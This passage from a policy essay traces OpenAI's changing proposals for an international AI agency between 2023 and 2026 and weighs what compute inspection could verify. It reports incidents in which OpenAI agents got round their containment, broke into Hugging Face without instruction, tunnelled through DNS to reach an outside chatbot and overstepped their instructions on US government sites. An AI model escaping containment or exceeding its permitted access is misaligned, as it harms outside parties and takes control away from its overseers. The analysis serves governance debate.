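An earlier paragraph of the post contains a more radical idea, which has attracted much less attention than the agency. The post says that the leading developers would need to coordinate, and gives two examples of how they could. Major governments could set up a joint project that absorbs many of the current ones, which is close to the merger Altman described to his staff in 2026. Or everyone could agree, backed by the power of the new organisation, to limit the growth of AI capability at the frontier to "a certain rate per year".

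A cap like this would slow down even a lab that passed every safety test. To enforce it, the agency would need a unit of capability, and OpenAI's leaders didn't propose one. Compute, the obvious substitute, works badly because algorithms also improve. If the agency let each lab double its training compute every year, and algorithms also became twice as efficient every year, the labs' effective compute would grow fourfold a year. After three years it would be 64 times the original amount instead of the intended eight. The agency would have to freeze compute completely to bring the growth back to a doubling. It would also have to know how fast the algorithms were improving, which labs like to keep secret.

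The cap would also have hurt the leading lab most. Since it applies at the frontier, a lab that was behind could presumably grow faster until it caught up, and after that no lab could pull ahead. In 2023 the leader was arguably OpenAI, so the cap would have restricted the company more than inspections would. It is probably the most demanding proposal in the post, and the wording is correspondingly weak. The post says only that "we could" agree to it.

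### Does the argument against stopping also sink the agency?

OpenAI's leaders considered whether the world should not build superintelligence at all. They thought it would bring enormous benefits and that stopping it would be risky and difficult. They argued that the benefits attract developers, the cost of building it falls each year, and the number of developers is growing quickly. Stopping them all would take "something like a global surveillance regime", they wrote, and even that might fail.

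This argument is also a problem for their own proposal. An agency with authority over any effort above a threshold would have to find every such effort, anywhere in the world, just as the enforcer of a ban at that threshold would. If a large training run can be detected by its chips and electricity use, either enforcer could detect it. Falling costs make the search harder for both. If the cost of a project halves every year, one that costs $1 billion today will cost about $1 million in ten years, and far more people can spend $1 million in secret.

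One advantage of the agency is that it gives developers less reason to hide than a ban would. Under a ban, anyone who wants to build superintelligence has to do it secretly, but an agency lets labs declare their work, accept inspections and carry on. Most labs would probably come forward, so inspectors could spend more of their time looking for the rest. Permitted labs might also stay ahead of secret ones and help defend against whatever they built, though this assumes that defence is possible and that the permitted labs' own systems are safe.

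This advantage shrinks as the rules become stricter. A lab has little to gain from cheating if the agency only asks for audits, but if the agency can hold back a profitable model for a year or enforce a cap on growth, the incentive to cheat gets closer to what it would be under a ban. So the surveillance argument shows that a ban would be harder to enforce than light regulation, but not that the agency could do without surveillance. OpenAI's leaders never said how much surveillance they would accept.

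### Support from the United Nations

Altman promoted the idea on a world tour in June 2023, citing the IAEA as a model for controlling a "very dangerous technology", according to RSIS (2023), a school of international studies in Singapore. On 12 June the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told reporters that he "would be favorable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA (MalaysiaNow, 2023). He added that only member states, not the UN's own staff, could create it (Common Dreams, 2023). Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, pitched the idea to President Biden and hoped that Britain would host the agency.

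Guterres's version was broader than OpenAI's. At the Security Council's first debate on AI, in July, Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, welcomed calls for a new UN body modelled on the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The IPCC assesses scientific evidence and does not carry out inspections. He wanted the body to spread the benefits of AI as well as monitor its risks. He supported the idea without committing to inspectors, and his immediate step was to set up an advisory board.

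The White House was less enthusiastic. CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* reports that Biden adviser Anne Neuberger said the administration wanted to deal with current misuse of AI before longer-term international efforts.

### Early attempts to fill in the design

Little detailed work existed on how such an agency would operate. On 3 June, in the online forum thread *Details on how an IAEA-style AI regulator would function?*, freedomandutility (2023) asked whether anyone was working out how an international AI regulator would function and monitor compliance. The first person to reply said "Not really", but pointed to a new paper by Yonadav Shavit on checking large training runs by monitoring compute, and to one from DeepMind on testing models for extreme risks. Both papers deal with inspection, and neither covers what a government should do about a country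 that refuses it.

*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, from the British nonprofit Centre for the Governance of AI, describes an organisation that certifies countries instead of companies. It would check whether a country's AI regulations meet a shared minimum and whether the government enforces them. Members would promise not to import goods containing AI from uncertified countries, so a government that stayed out would lose trade. A few major countries could start the organisation before others joined. The design includes a penalty and a way to grow, which the OpenAI post lacks, but it covers only civilian AI.

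Cosmos' *Redlining the robots* describes an agency based on exchange. Countries with advanced AI, such as the United States and China, would share some of it, and red lines would prohibit uses such as weaponised or uncontainable AI. This is much closer to the IAEA's original bargain than anything OpenAI's leaders wrote.

### Why nuclear specialists doubted the model

Several experts on nuclear controls thought the comparison was poor. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) argued that states act together only after they agree that a threat is credible and what it consists of. States had agreed on this for nuclear weapons, but nobody had yet established a believable path from a computer program to the end of the world. Stewart therefore argued that researchers should look for such paths before anyone designed controls for AI.

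Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board and is thanked in the post's acknowledgements, partly agreed. She told CyberScoop that these discussions were perhaps ahead of their time, and that political will might come once companies were building systems that clearly threatened civilisation. But she also asked whether we have to wait for a catastrophe first.

Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, replies in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that it is too simple to say the shock of Hiroshima persuaded world leaders to stop the spread of the bomb. Some of them believed they couldn't stop it, and the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to them as AI's does now. Governments also had no clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses to start from, so they negotiated one, and most later crises were arguments about where it lay.

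I think Stewart's condition is valid, but governments can meet it gradually. In 2023, nobody had evidence that developers can lose control of their systems on a small scale. The break-ins by AI models in 2026 are such evidence, but they aren't evidence of a path to extinction.

Afina and Lewis (2023) raised a more technical objection in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*. They consider the IAEA's inspections extraordinarily successful but attribute much of that success to physics. A bomb requires special materials that are hard to get and leave traces inspectors can measure, whereas AI is essentially software that has countless ordinary uses and that anyone can copy.

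The best answer is that training still needs hardware. Only a handful of companies make the most powerful chips, and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested controlling where those chips go and licensing the data centres that use them. Lennart Heim, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, said that of the ways to govern AI, compute was "the best one we have available", though he admitted that better algorithms would weaken it. But chip controls answer only half of the objection. Scharre warned that one person could leak a finished model, and the controls would then do little to get it back. This is why the agency's power to set security levels matters.

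Afina and Lewis preferred something like the US Food and Drug Administration, with gradual launches, strict audits and risk assessments. This is fairly close to what OpenAI's leaders proposed, since audits, safety tests and limits on deployment are much more like drug regulation than like counting plutonium. The disagreement is therefore partly over the label. The two sides still differed on whether extinction deserves so much attention and on the international body, which Afina and Lewis wanted to model on the IPCC.

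According to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, Stewart also worried that private companies dominate AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) later added that governments have no monopoly on the necessary chips, talent or knowledge. This objection seems weaker, because the IAEA already inspects privately owned plants under agreements with their governments, and a government can require a company to admit inspectors.

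The concern about speed is harder to answer. Foreign Policy's *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI* (2023) called the hope of building such an institution fast enough "likely a pipe dream", given the history of nuclear arms control. The dates support this, since more than fifty years passed between Hiroshima and the Additional Protocol, and OpenAI's leaders thought the systems they were worried about might arrive within ten years.

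Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the charity Longview Philanthropy, pointed out that nuclear controls "started off really weak and have gotten better over time". The voluntary steps in OpenAI's plan could likewise start immediately. But an agency that improves slowly is useful only if it has enough time, and OpenAI's leaders themselves estimated that it might not have enough.

Robichaud questioned why countries would join. He said most IAEA members are "in it for the carrots", such as help with radiotherapy or power stations. It wasn't clear that countries would need an agency's help to benefit from AI, since companies were already selling it. Scharre replied that members could get easier access to very capable models for scientific research, but not for making biological weapons. That might work if the strongest models stay scarce and their owners agree to share them. OpenAI's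 leaders did not offer governments this kind of incentive in May 2023.

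## How did OpenAI's position change between 2023 and late 2026?

After 2023 Altman kept mentioning the idea of an IAEA for AI, usually in a sentence or two of a longer speech. But by 2025 OpenAI's written policy called for very few new rules for existing models, and Altman was telling Congress not to make developers get approval before a release. In June 2026 the company proposed mandatory national rules, and it asked for broader ones after its agents escaped an environment meant to contain them. Its written proposals that year still did not include an international inspector.

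### One model among several

In February 2024 Altman told the World Governments Summit in Dubai, by video link, that AI needed a body like the IAEA. That May, on the *All-In* podcast, he said he expected frontier systems to become capable of serious harm across borders fairly soon, and he wanted an international agency to make sure that developers had tested the most powerful ones. He said the rules might cover only models trained on computers costing more than $10 billion, or even $100 billion, to spare startups. No lab had trained a model on such a computer in 2024, but the largest AI data centres have since cost more than $10 billion. He also worried about too much regulation, and preferred an agency to a detailed statute because he thought the statute would be out of date within a year.

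Two months later he wrote an article for the *Washington Post*, *Who Will Control the Future of AI?*, describing a contest between the United States and its allies and authoritarian governments to lead in AI. He wanted an American-led coalition with better security at the labs, more data centres and power stations, clear rules on exports, and new international norms. He recalled his earlier support for something like the IAEA to set those norms, but called it "just one potential model". He suggested that governments could instead link up their AI safety institutes, the national bodies that test advanced models, or copy ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet domain names.

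Altman attached an investment fund to the plan for linked institutes. Countries that agreed to follow democratic rules for AI could use the fund to build their own computing capacity, which gave governments a reason to join that OpenAI's 2023 proposal lacked. But a coalition of democracies would struggle to do the IAEA's job, because the IAEA inspects countries that distrust each other. A body that exists partly to keep the United States ahead of China is unlikely to get its inspectors into Chinese labs. Altman acknowledged that setting norms would mean talking to China, but he didn't explain why China would accept rules from a coalition trying to outcompete it.

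### Against approval before release

On 8 May 2025, almost two years after asking senators to create an agency to license powerful AI, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring developers to get government approval before releasing powerful models would be "disastrous" for America's lead. He also said it was hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of state rules, and asked for a light federal framework. The government's approach to AI had also changed since his earlier testimony. President Trump had revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and the 2025 hearing was about how to win the AI race.

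The two testimonies are almost consistent. In 2023 Altman wanted licences only for systems approaching AGI, so he could oppose approval for existing models without having changed his mind. But he had also wanted models to pass tests for dangerous abilities before release, and an agency that can revoke a developer's licence when its model fails is, in practice, deciding whether the developer may release that model.

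OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) distinguished between existing and future systems by describing two schools of thought. In the first, AI is a "normal technology", so society has time to adapt and ordinary policy will work. OpenAI put AI of roughly current ability in this category and wanted minimal extra burdens on most developers and almost all uses of it. It said such AI should certainly not face a "50-state patchwork" of regulation.

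If superintelligence instead arrived faster than society could adjust, OpenAI doubted that typical regulation could do much. It expected to work closely with the executive branches of several countries and with agencies such as the safety institutes, particularly on bioterrorism and AI that improves itself. It also thought frontier labs should agree on shared safety principles and ways to reduce racing, and asked whether the whole field should slow down as it approached recursive self-improvement.

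None of this amounted to an agency. OpenAI compared the standards it wanted to building codes and fire standards, but it proposed no equivalent of the city inspectors who enforce building codes and can close a building. If ordinary regulation is too weak for superintelligence, that seems like a reason to design something stronger in advance, but OpenAI mostly offered close cooperation between labs and officials, to be worked out later.

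### The IAEA returns in New Delhi

Altman mentioned the IAEA again on 19 February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi. He said that early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and that by the end of 2028 data centres might contain more of the world's intellectual capacity than exists outside them. According to dig.watch's transcript, he expected that the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", and especially wanted such a body to be able to react quickly when circumstances change.

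In 2023, OpenAI's leaders listed inspections, audits and limits on deployment as the agency's tasks, but in New Delhi Altman mentioned only coordination and rapid response. The IAEA is a strange model for rapid response, because its Board has acted slowly on Iran. Altman may have used the comparison, as many people do, to mean only "a serious international body".

Most of the speech was about power. Altman argued that sharing control of AI means accepting that some things will go wrong to avoid one enormous failure in which somebody gains total control. In *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published that April, he returned to the danger of a few people holding that much power. An international agency fits this concern fairly well, since it could restrain whoever was ahead, but an agency strong enough to do that would itself hold a lot of power.

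He also defended "iterative deployment", OpenAI's long-standing practice of releasing gradually stronger models so that society can get used to each one. He thought this was working surprisingly well. But the practice doesn't help society get used to models that only OpenAI's staff can use.

### A test that nobody can fail

In June 2026 OpenAI published *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which made detailed proposals for American law. It said that existing systems showed early signs of recursive self-improvement, because AI was already speeding up AI development. OpenAI warned that existing institutions were not equipped for this and that governments needed to see how frontier capabilities were changing so they could judge whether to add safeguards or coordinate internationally.

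The main new duty was for developers to submit their models for evaluation before release by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic governance of frontier AI* pointed out that the requirement therefore binds developers only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. Several duties also depended on the term "severe risk", which was left undefined.

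This was a real change from 2025, when OpenAI wanted minimal new burdens. It was technically compatible with Altman's testimony, because a compulsory test is different from compulsory approval. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the commentator Zvi called it an excellent start and strongly agreed with OpenAI that CAISI should be in charge and that power should not be concentrated in the National Security Agency.

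OpenAI had also become more supportive of state AI regulation. Its *Public policy agenda* backed safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, including "enforceable accountability" for developers that neglect their duties. The company hoped that similar state laws would add up to a national standard. By 15 July Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, was presenting state laws as a step towards a federal standard and then a global framework led by the United States (Lehane, 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*).

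### The Hugging Face break-in

That same month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards so that the tests would show their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and, without being instructed to, Hugging Face's systems.

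The attack happened during OpenAI's internal testing, and that is the most important fact for the argument about outside rules. Much of the debate in Washington had been about whether a government should test models before their public release and be able to block them. Even a perfect system of approval before release could have missed this attack. Some of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had not chosen to take part in the experiment. The usual case for leaving internal testing to the company is much weaker when that testing can damage outsiders.

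The break-in also fits badly with the two categories OpenAI had used in November 2025. The agents were not superintelligent, and OpenAI later said the incident was not a direct result of recursive self-improvement. But existing law does not handle such agents well either. Altman's 2023 idea of licensing the development of powerful models, as well as their release, would have covered them better than anything OpenAI had proposed since.

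### The staff letter

Also in July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other frontier labs signed an open letter, which Constantin lists among the calls that led up to OpenAI's November proposal. A letter can't show how dangerous a model is, but these employees' concern deserves more weight than a similar petition from strangers. People who work at a lab may see systems that nobody outside can examine, and they have financial reasons to hope that their employer continues unhindered.

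It also points to a problem with relying on staff. Governments and the public can learn about unreleased models from employees willing to speak, from what the company discloses, or after something goes wrong. An outside inspector could have similar access without being paid by the lab.

### Two pauses in three months

OpenAI first halted model development in July, after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack. In August it said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, its next major model, and was pausing some work and slowing the model's development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). "Critical" is a risk level in OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, linked the slower pace to Astra and to the attack, and promised more secure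 research environments and closer monitoring of models' written reasoning.

These measures did not stop an agent in a training environment from contacting a public chatbot outside it on 20 September. The agent was working on a task that involved looking up information. It had used its built-in search tool and had tried and failed to reach a search engine directly. It then found that the environment did not properly filter DNS requests, the messages computers use to look up internet addresses, and used them to reach the chatbot. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

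On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its latest models, as well as any use of them that involved tools. ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to developers continued as normal. The company judged the escape less serious than the earlier incidents, but decided to abandon the training run and start a new one with more safeguards. 北京商报 reported that the agent escaped even though its training already penalised escapes of this kind.

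Hours before it announced the pause, OpenAI had disclosed another set of incidents from the summer, in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that some agents found developer keys for data at the Department of Education, and others reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet. The agents do not appear to have disclosed any non-public information. OpenAI's incident report tied the pause to the escape on 20 September rather than to these incidents.

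In September, the monitoring worked quickly, people responded, and the company stopped work that it presumably very much wanted to continue. This is better than many critics would have predicted. But as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, the improvements OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI also decided by itself what to pause and for how long. It said it would resume "only when we are confident" that it had added safeguards, with nobody outside the company to check whether that confidence was justified.

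A voluntary pause also doesn't restrain competitors, so if only careful labs pause, less careful ones can catch up. OpenAI later wrote that this pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is its best practical argument for shared rules.

### September's proposals

OpenAI's tone had already changed before the second pause. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay urging "extreme caution" about the rapid rise of machine intelligence. According to *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* (Abdullahi, 2026), Pachocki thought labs might have to slow down as AI did more of the research and monitoring became less reliable.

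On 9 September OpenAI's policy team turned this into demands. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) asked Congress for mandatory national rules that depend on a model's capabilities and apply to the handful of labs building the strongest systems. Developers would have to monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that violates people's intentions or the limits they set. OpenAI was working on a system for monitoring its own frontier models, "including internal use", and hoped it would inform federal policy. If a model got past another organisation's security controls during development or testing and gained material access to protected systems or confidential information, its developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing, even if the model had not changed or destroyed anything. This notification rule brings Hugging Face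 to mind.

Lehane also endorsed four California bills, including one on certifying independent organisations to assess AI risks and another on standards for AI auditors. He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. Internationally, he wanted compatible ways of measuring capabilities and of deciding when development should "slow or stop", even if that meant slower progress, but he didn't say who would make that decision.

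On 15 September OpenAI said it was also working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 21 September, two days before Altman spoke at the UN, OpenAI set out its international plan in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. It wanted the United States to lead other countries in developing shared technical standards for frontier models, especially for recursive self-improvement. It wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that nobody should pursue it until it could be done safely. It also listed building an automated AI researcher among its main goals, while keeping people involved in the process.

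CAISI and national industry bodies would run the work, building on AI safety institutes in ten other countries, including Britain, France, India, Japan and Kenya. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, describes three subjects that the standards might cover:

- **Measurement.** Labs would track progress relevant to self-improvement and how much research AI carries out on its own inside the company.
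- **Human oversight.** The standards would identify which automated research processes should trigger immediate review by a person.
- **Incidents.** Labs would classify, track and report them using common levels of severity.

All three cover work inside the lab, so the plan addresses a weakness in rules about releases that had become clear over the summer. A government that knew how much of a lab's research ran without people could focus on the right risks before a product appeared. But OpenAI said the standards would "not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether to put them into law.

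OpenAI compared this to aviation and financial stability, where countries share technical standards and keep their national authority. The comparison is reasonable for writing standards, but national aviation regulators can also ground aircraft. The plan depends on governments having similar powers over AI and being willing to use them. Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*, noted that Washington was making tentative approaches to China about AI. China was not one of the ten countries whose institutes OpenAI wanted to build on. The plan is much closer to the network of institutes that Altman described in 2024 than to the IAEA.

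Altman said more at the Security Council on 23 September. France had convened the meeting, the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In Stanciuc's account, Altman said the two main dangers were people losing control of the future to AI and AI concentrating power in too few hands. He said that companies should not train models unless they can make a strong case that the models will stay under human control. This rule is demanding because it applies before a model exists.

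Altman asked for common standards on testing, risk assessment and human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and "verify compliance". He also wanted rapid incident reports and secure channels between governments, technical experts and infrastructure operators. Verification goes beyond the plan of two days earlier, but Altman did not say who would do it or what would happen if a lab did not comply. He also told the Council that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone.

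The timing is uncomfortable because some OpenAI staff already knew about the 20 September escape when the company published its plan for incident reports and when Altman asked the Council for rapid ones. OpenAI's reviewers knew within about 20 minutes, but the public didn't hear until 25 September. Five days is not long for an investigation, and OpenAI may have told officials privately. Still, the public had to wait until OpenAI was ready, which a reporting rule with a deadline would change.

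### From standards to limits

In October Altman reportedly told his staff that he favoured an agency that enforces safety standards, a stronger idea than anything in the September plan. On 21 October, two days after The Information reported the talk, OpenAI published the second part of its policy blueprint, on cybersecurity. In it, OpenAI promised concrete proposals soon on "pacing the frontier", which would combine joint action by labs with government measures to change incentives and help with monitoring. Early in November Altman again stressed that people must keep control over superintelligence, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*.

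In their 30 November post, Altman and Greg Brockman called for "evolving limits" on AI capability itself, in addition to proof of safeguards at each threshold. Most of OpenAI's earlier proposals had focused on whether a lab had made its model safe. Altman and Brockman now argued that this might not be enough, because even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

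Altman said the limits could rise if researchers became more confident in their safety methods or if people became more capable themselves, in a statement quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. The post suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. If Pachocki was right that monitoring was already becoming less reliable, that threshold may be quite close, but Altman and Brockman did not say where it should be.

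In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested a cap on yearly growth, which would have slowed even the safest labs. Under Altman and Brockman's 2026 proposal, a lab with excellent safeguards could move on as soon as it had demonstrated them and the shared limit allowed it, while a lab without them would have to stop completely. This seems better aimed at the danger, but it requires someone to judge the safeguards, and Altman and Brockman didn't say who. If each lab judges its own, the rule will restrain overconfident labs the least.

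Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on learning technology, concluded that the OpenAI post was a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little unfair, since a limit that changes can still restrict a company, as long as that company is not the one changing it. But the proposal did not yet limit anything, because it set no number and named no judge. The post left society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, without describing how society would decide.

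### Four versions compared

The table compares OpenAI's published texts and Altman's UN briefing with the reported talk. It leaves out details of the talk that appear in only one retelling.

| | May 2023 post | September 2026 plan and UN briefing | October 2026 talk, as reported | November 2026 post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who sets the rules?** | Not stated | CAISI, with national industry bodies and other countries' institutes; governments decide whether to make the standards law | Not stated | Frontier labs agree on limits; society decides how far AI should exceed people |
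| **Who inspects?** | An international agency | Not stated, though countries should be able to verify compliance | Not stated; the IAEA model implies an international agency | Not stated |
| **What triggers oversight?** | A project passes a capability or compute threshold | The standards focus on frontier capability; certain automated research triggers human review | Not stated | A model approaches a capability threshold; the first one is not stated |
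| **What follows a breach?** | The agency could restrict deployment; any penalty for defying it is not stated | Not stated | The agency would enforce the standards; how is not stated | Not stated |

None of the four has a penalty as clear as losing a licence, the penalty Altman had proposed to the Senate for American labs.

### Constancy, retreat or different audiences?

OpenAI has been most consistent about slowing down. In early 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* said that the most advanced labs might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models. It also suggested independent review before training and public standards for when to stop a training run. These ideas faded in 2025 but came back strongly in 2026. OpenAI had therefore raised the subject before its agents embarrassed it.

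Altman has also continued to support an international agency, though always loosely. He raised the idea in 2023, 2024 and 2026, in front of senators, foreign governments and his own employees, and hedged it nearly every time. His support has had little downside for him because no government has offered to create the agency.

OpenAI retreated on binding powers. Altman asked for licences in 2023 but opposed government approval in 2025. His defenders can argue that he always meant strict rules for dangerous future systems and light rules for the rest. That explains his 2025 testimony fairly well, but not OpenAI's position in September 2026. By then the company was reporting early signs of self-improvement and could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its next model. If strict rules were meant for dangerous systems, the time for them was surely close, yet OpenAI specified that its international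 standards would not be licences.

A company that wanted the agency could still reasonably ask for shared standards first, because governments may agree on measurements years before they agree on an inspector. OpenAI wrote several times in 2026 that the perfect should not be the enemy of the good. But if it still wanted the agency, one would expect its written plans to include the agency as the eventual goal, as they did in 2023. The November post did not name anyone to check compliance.

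OpenAI also adjusted its emphasis to its audience. It told Americans that the United States should lead, and it told the Security Council that no single country should be able to use AI to impose its worldview on everyone else. The two statements are compatible. Audience can't be the main explanation for OpenAI's changes in position, however, because Altman made opposite requests about licensing to two Senate committees. The change of administration and the race with China probably explain more of the move away from licences in 2025. OpenAI began moving back towards mandatory rules in June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, but the incidents and the jump in capabilities probably explain why it went further in September.

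Overall, OpenAI retreated from its 2023 position and then partly returned to it. Domestically, it again supported compulsory testing and monitoring, but not a regulator that can refuse a release. Internationally, its published proposals were still weaker in November 2026 than in May 2023. The only recent sign of a full return is the talk Altman gave privately in October.

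## What would an AI agency inspect, and could it tell who complies?

Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are suited to inspection because they are scarce, easy to measure and impossible to copy. None of the things an AI agency could inspect has all three advantages. Chips come closest, while the finished model, which is what people worry about, has almost none of them.

| | Scarce? | Visible from outside? | Measurable? | Hard to copy? |
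|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear material** | Yes | Sometimes, through traces | Yes, with a small error | Yes |
| **AI chips** | Yes, few firms can make them | Not individually | Yes, inspectors can count them | Yes |
| **Data centres** | Large ones are | Large ones are | Yes | Yes |
| **Electricity** | No | Large loads are | Yes, but a meter doesn't show what the power is for | Does not apply |
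| **Training runs** | Only the largest | Barely | Only with the lab's records | Costly to repeat, but cheaper every year |
| **Model weights** | No | No | Yes, with access | No |
| **Test results** | No | No | Yes, but they depend on the test | Does not apply |

The argument for inspecting chips is that few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements and describes a very narrow supply chain. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three companies make the memory, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because it would be too large and complex. In this respect chips may be easier to control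 than uranium, which many countries mine.

But an agency learns less from counting chips than from counting uranium. Highly enriched uranium has few innocent uses, so a missing 25 kg is alarming. A chip can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model in the afternoon, and it looks the same afterwards. A chip count shows who is able to break a rule, but the agency needs other evidence to learn who has broken one.

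After training ends, inspectors can't even use the chips to find a model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fits on a one-terabyte portable drive and can be copied for almost nothing. Inspectors therefore have their best chance of finding it during training, which needs a building full of hardware.

### How large is a training run?

Suppose a lab trains a model with 10²⁶ operations, a common threshold in proposals to regulate AI. Each of its chips can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that the lab gets 40% of this speed:

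10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

To finish in 90 days, the lab needs about 32,000 chips. If each one draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site uses about 45 MW.

Satellites can find a site like that. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a program by the researcher Joshua Clymer that recognises data centres in satellite images. In his sample, it found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. A 10 MW data centre has cooling towers or large chiller plants that are unusual for a building of its size, while the cooling equipment of a 1 MW data centre looks like a supermarket's or a hospital's. Electricity records have a similar limit, since smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power day and night.

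The run gets smaller as algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They used the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to put every model on one scale of capability, and then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The parameter k measures how much extra compute raises a model's capability, and b measures the quality of its algorithms. Data from three families of Meta's Llama models give an estimate of 0.168 for k. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

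At that rate, the lab in the example could get the same capability a year later with about 5,400 chips and 7.5 MW, and after two years with about 900 chips and 1.25 MW. The site's power demand would fall below 10 MW in roughly ten months, so a satellite search that works well when governments sign an agreement could stop working before the agency has trained its first inspectors.

The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold one, depending mainly on which Llama family they used to estimate k. They also assumed the same rate of progress at every scale, but didn't have enough data to test this. And a secret project wouldn't automatically know the best labs' methods, so it might need far more compute than those labs do. But even a threefold yearly improvement would take the run below 10 MW in about 16 months.

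Frontier labs may already be training models with less compute than the threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December 2026 that the company had used under 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that an Anthropic co-founder had confirmed that the figure includes the later stages of training, and said this seemed like "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models could still be above the threshold, since Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models released that year.

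That co-founder, Sam McCandlish, warned that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs on its own can miss capable models, and said it had already left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June. By the same arithmetic, a 10²⁵ run needs about 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW. The lower threshold would cover more models, but a satellite search would probably miss a data centre just big enough for such a run.

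OpenAI's 2023 hope of tracking compute and energy was reasonable at the time, and Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, still argued that training compute was the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve oversight. The measure has weakened because labs now train models differently. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, took 90–99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Labs now rely much more on later training and on data that other models generate, and existing rules often don't count the compute used for either. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, wrote that companies were also turning to "reasoning", in which a model uses more compute each time it answers.

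Tracking compute could still achieve some of what was hoped in 2023. McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation of AI research, and a frontier lab needs far more of it for experiments and serving customers than for any single training run. An agency that tracked chips and electricity could probably find every large lab. It would have to go inside each one to learn what it was training, so it would do better to inspect whole companies than to wait for a training run that exceeds a set threshold.

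### Finding the chips

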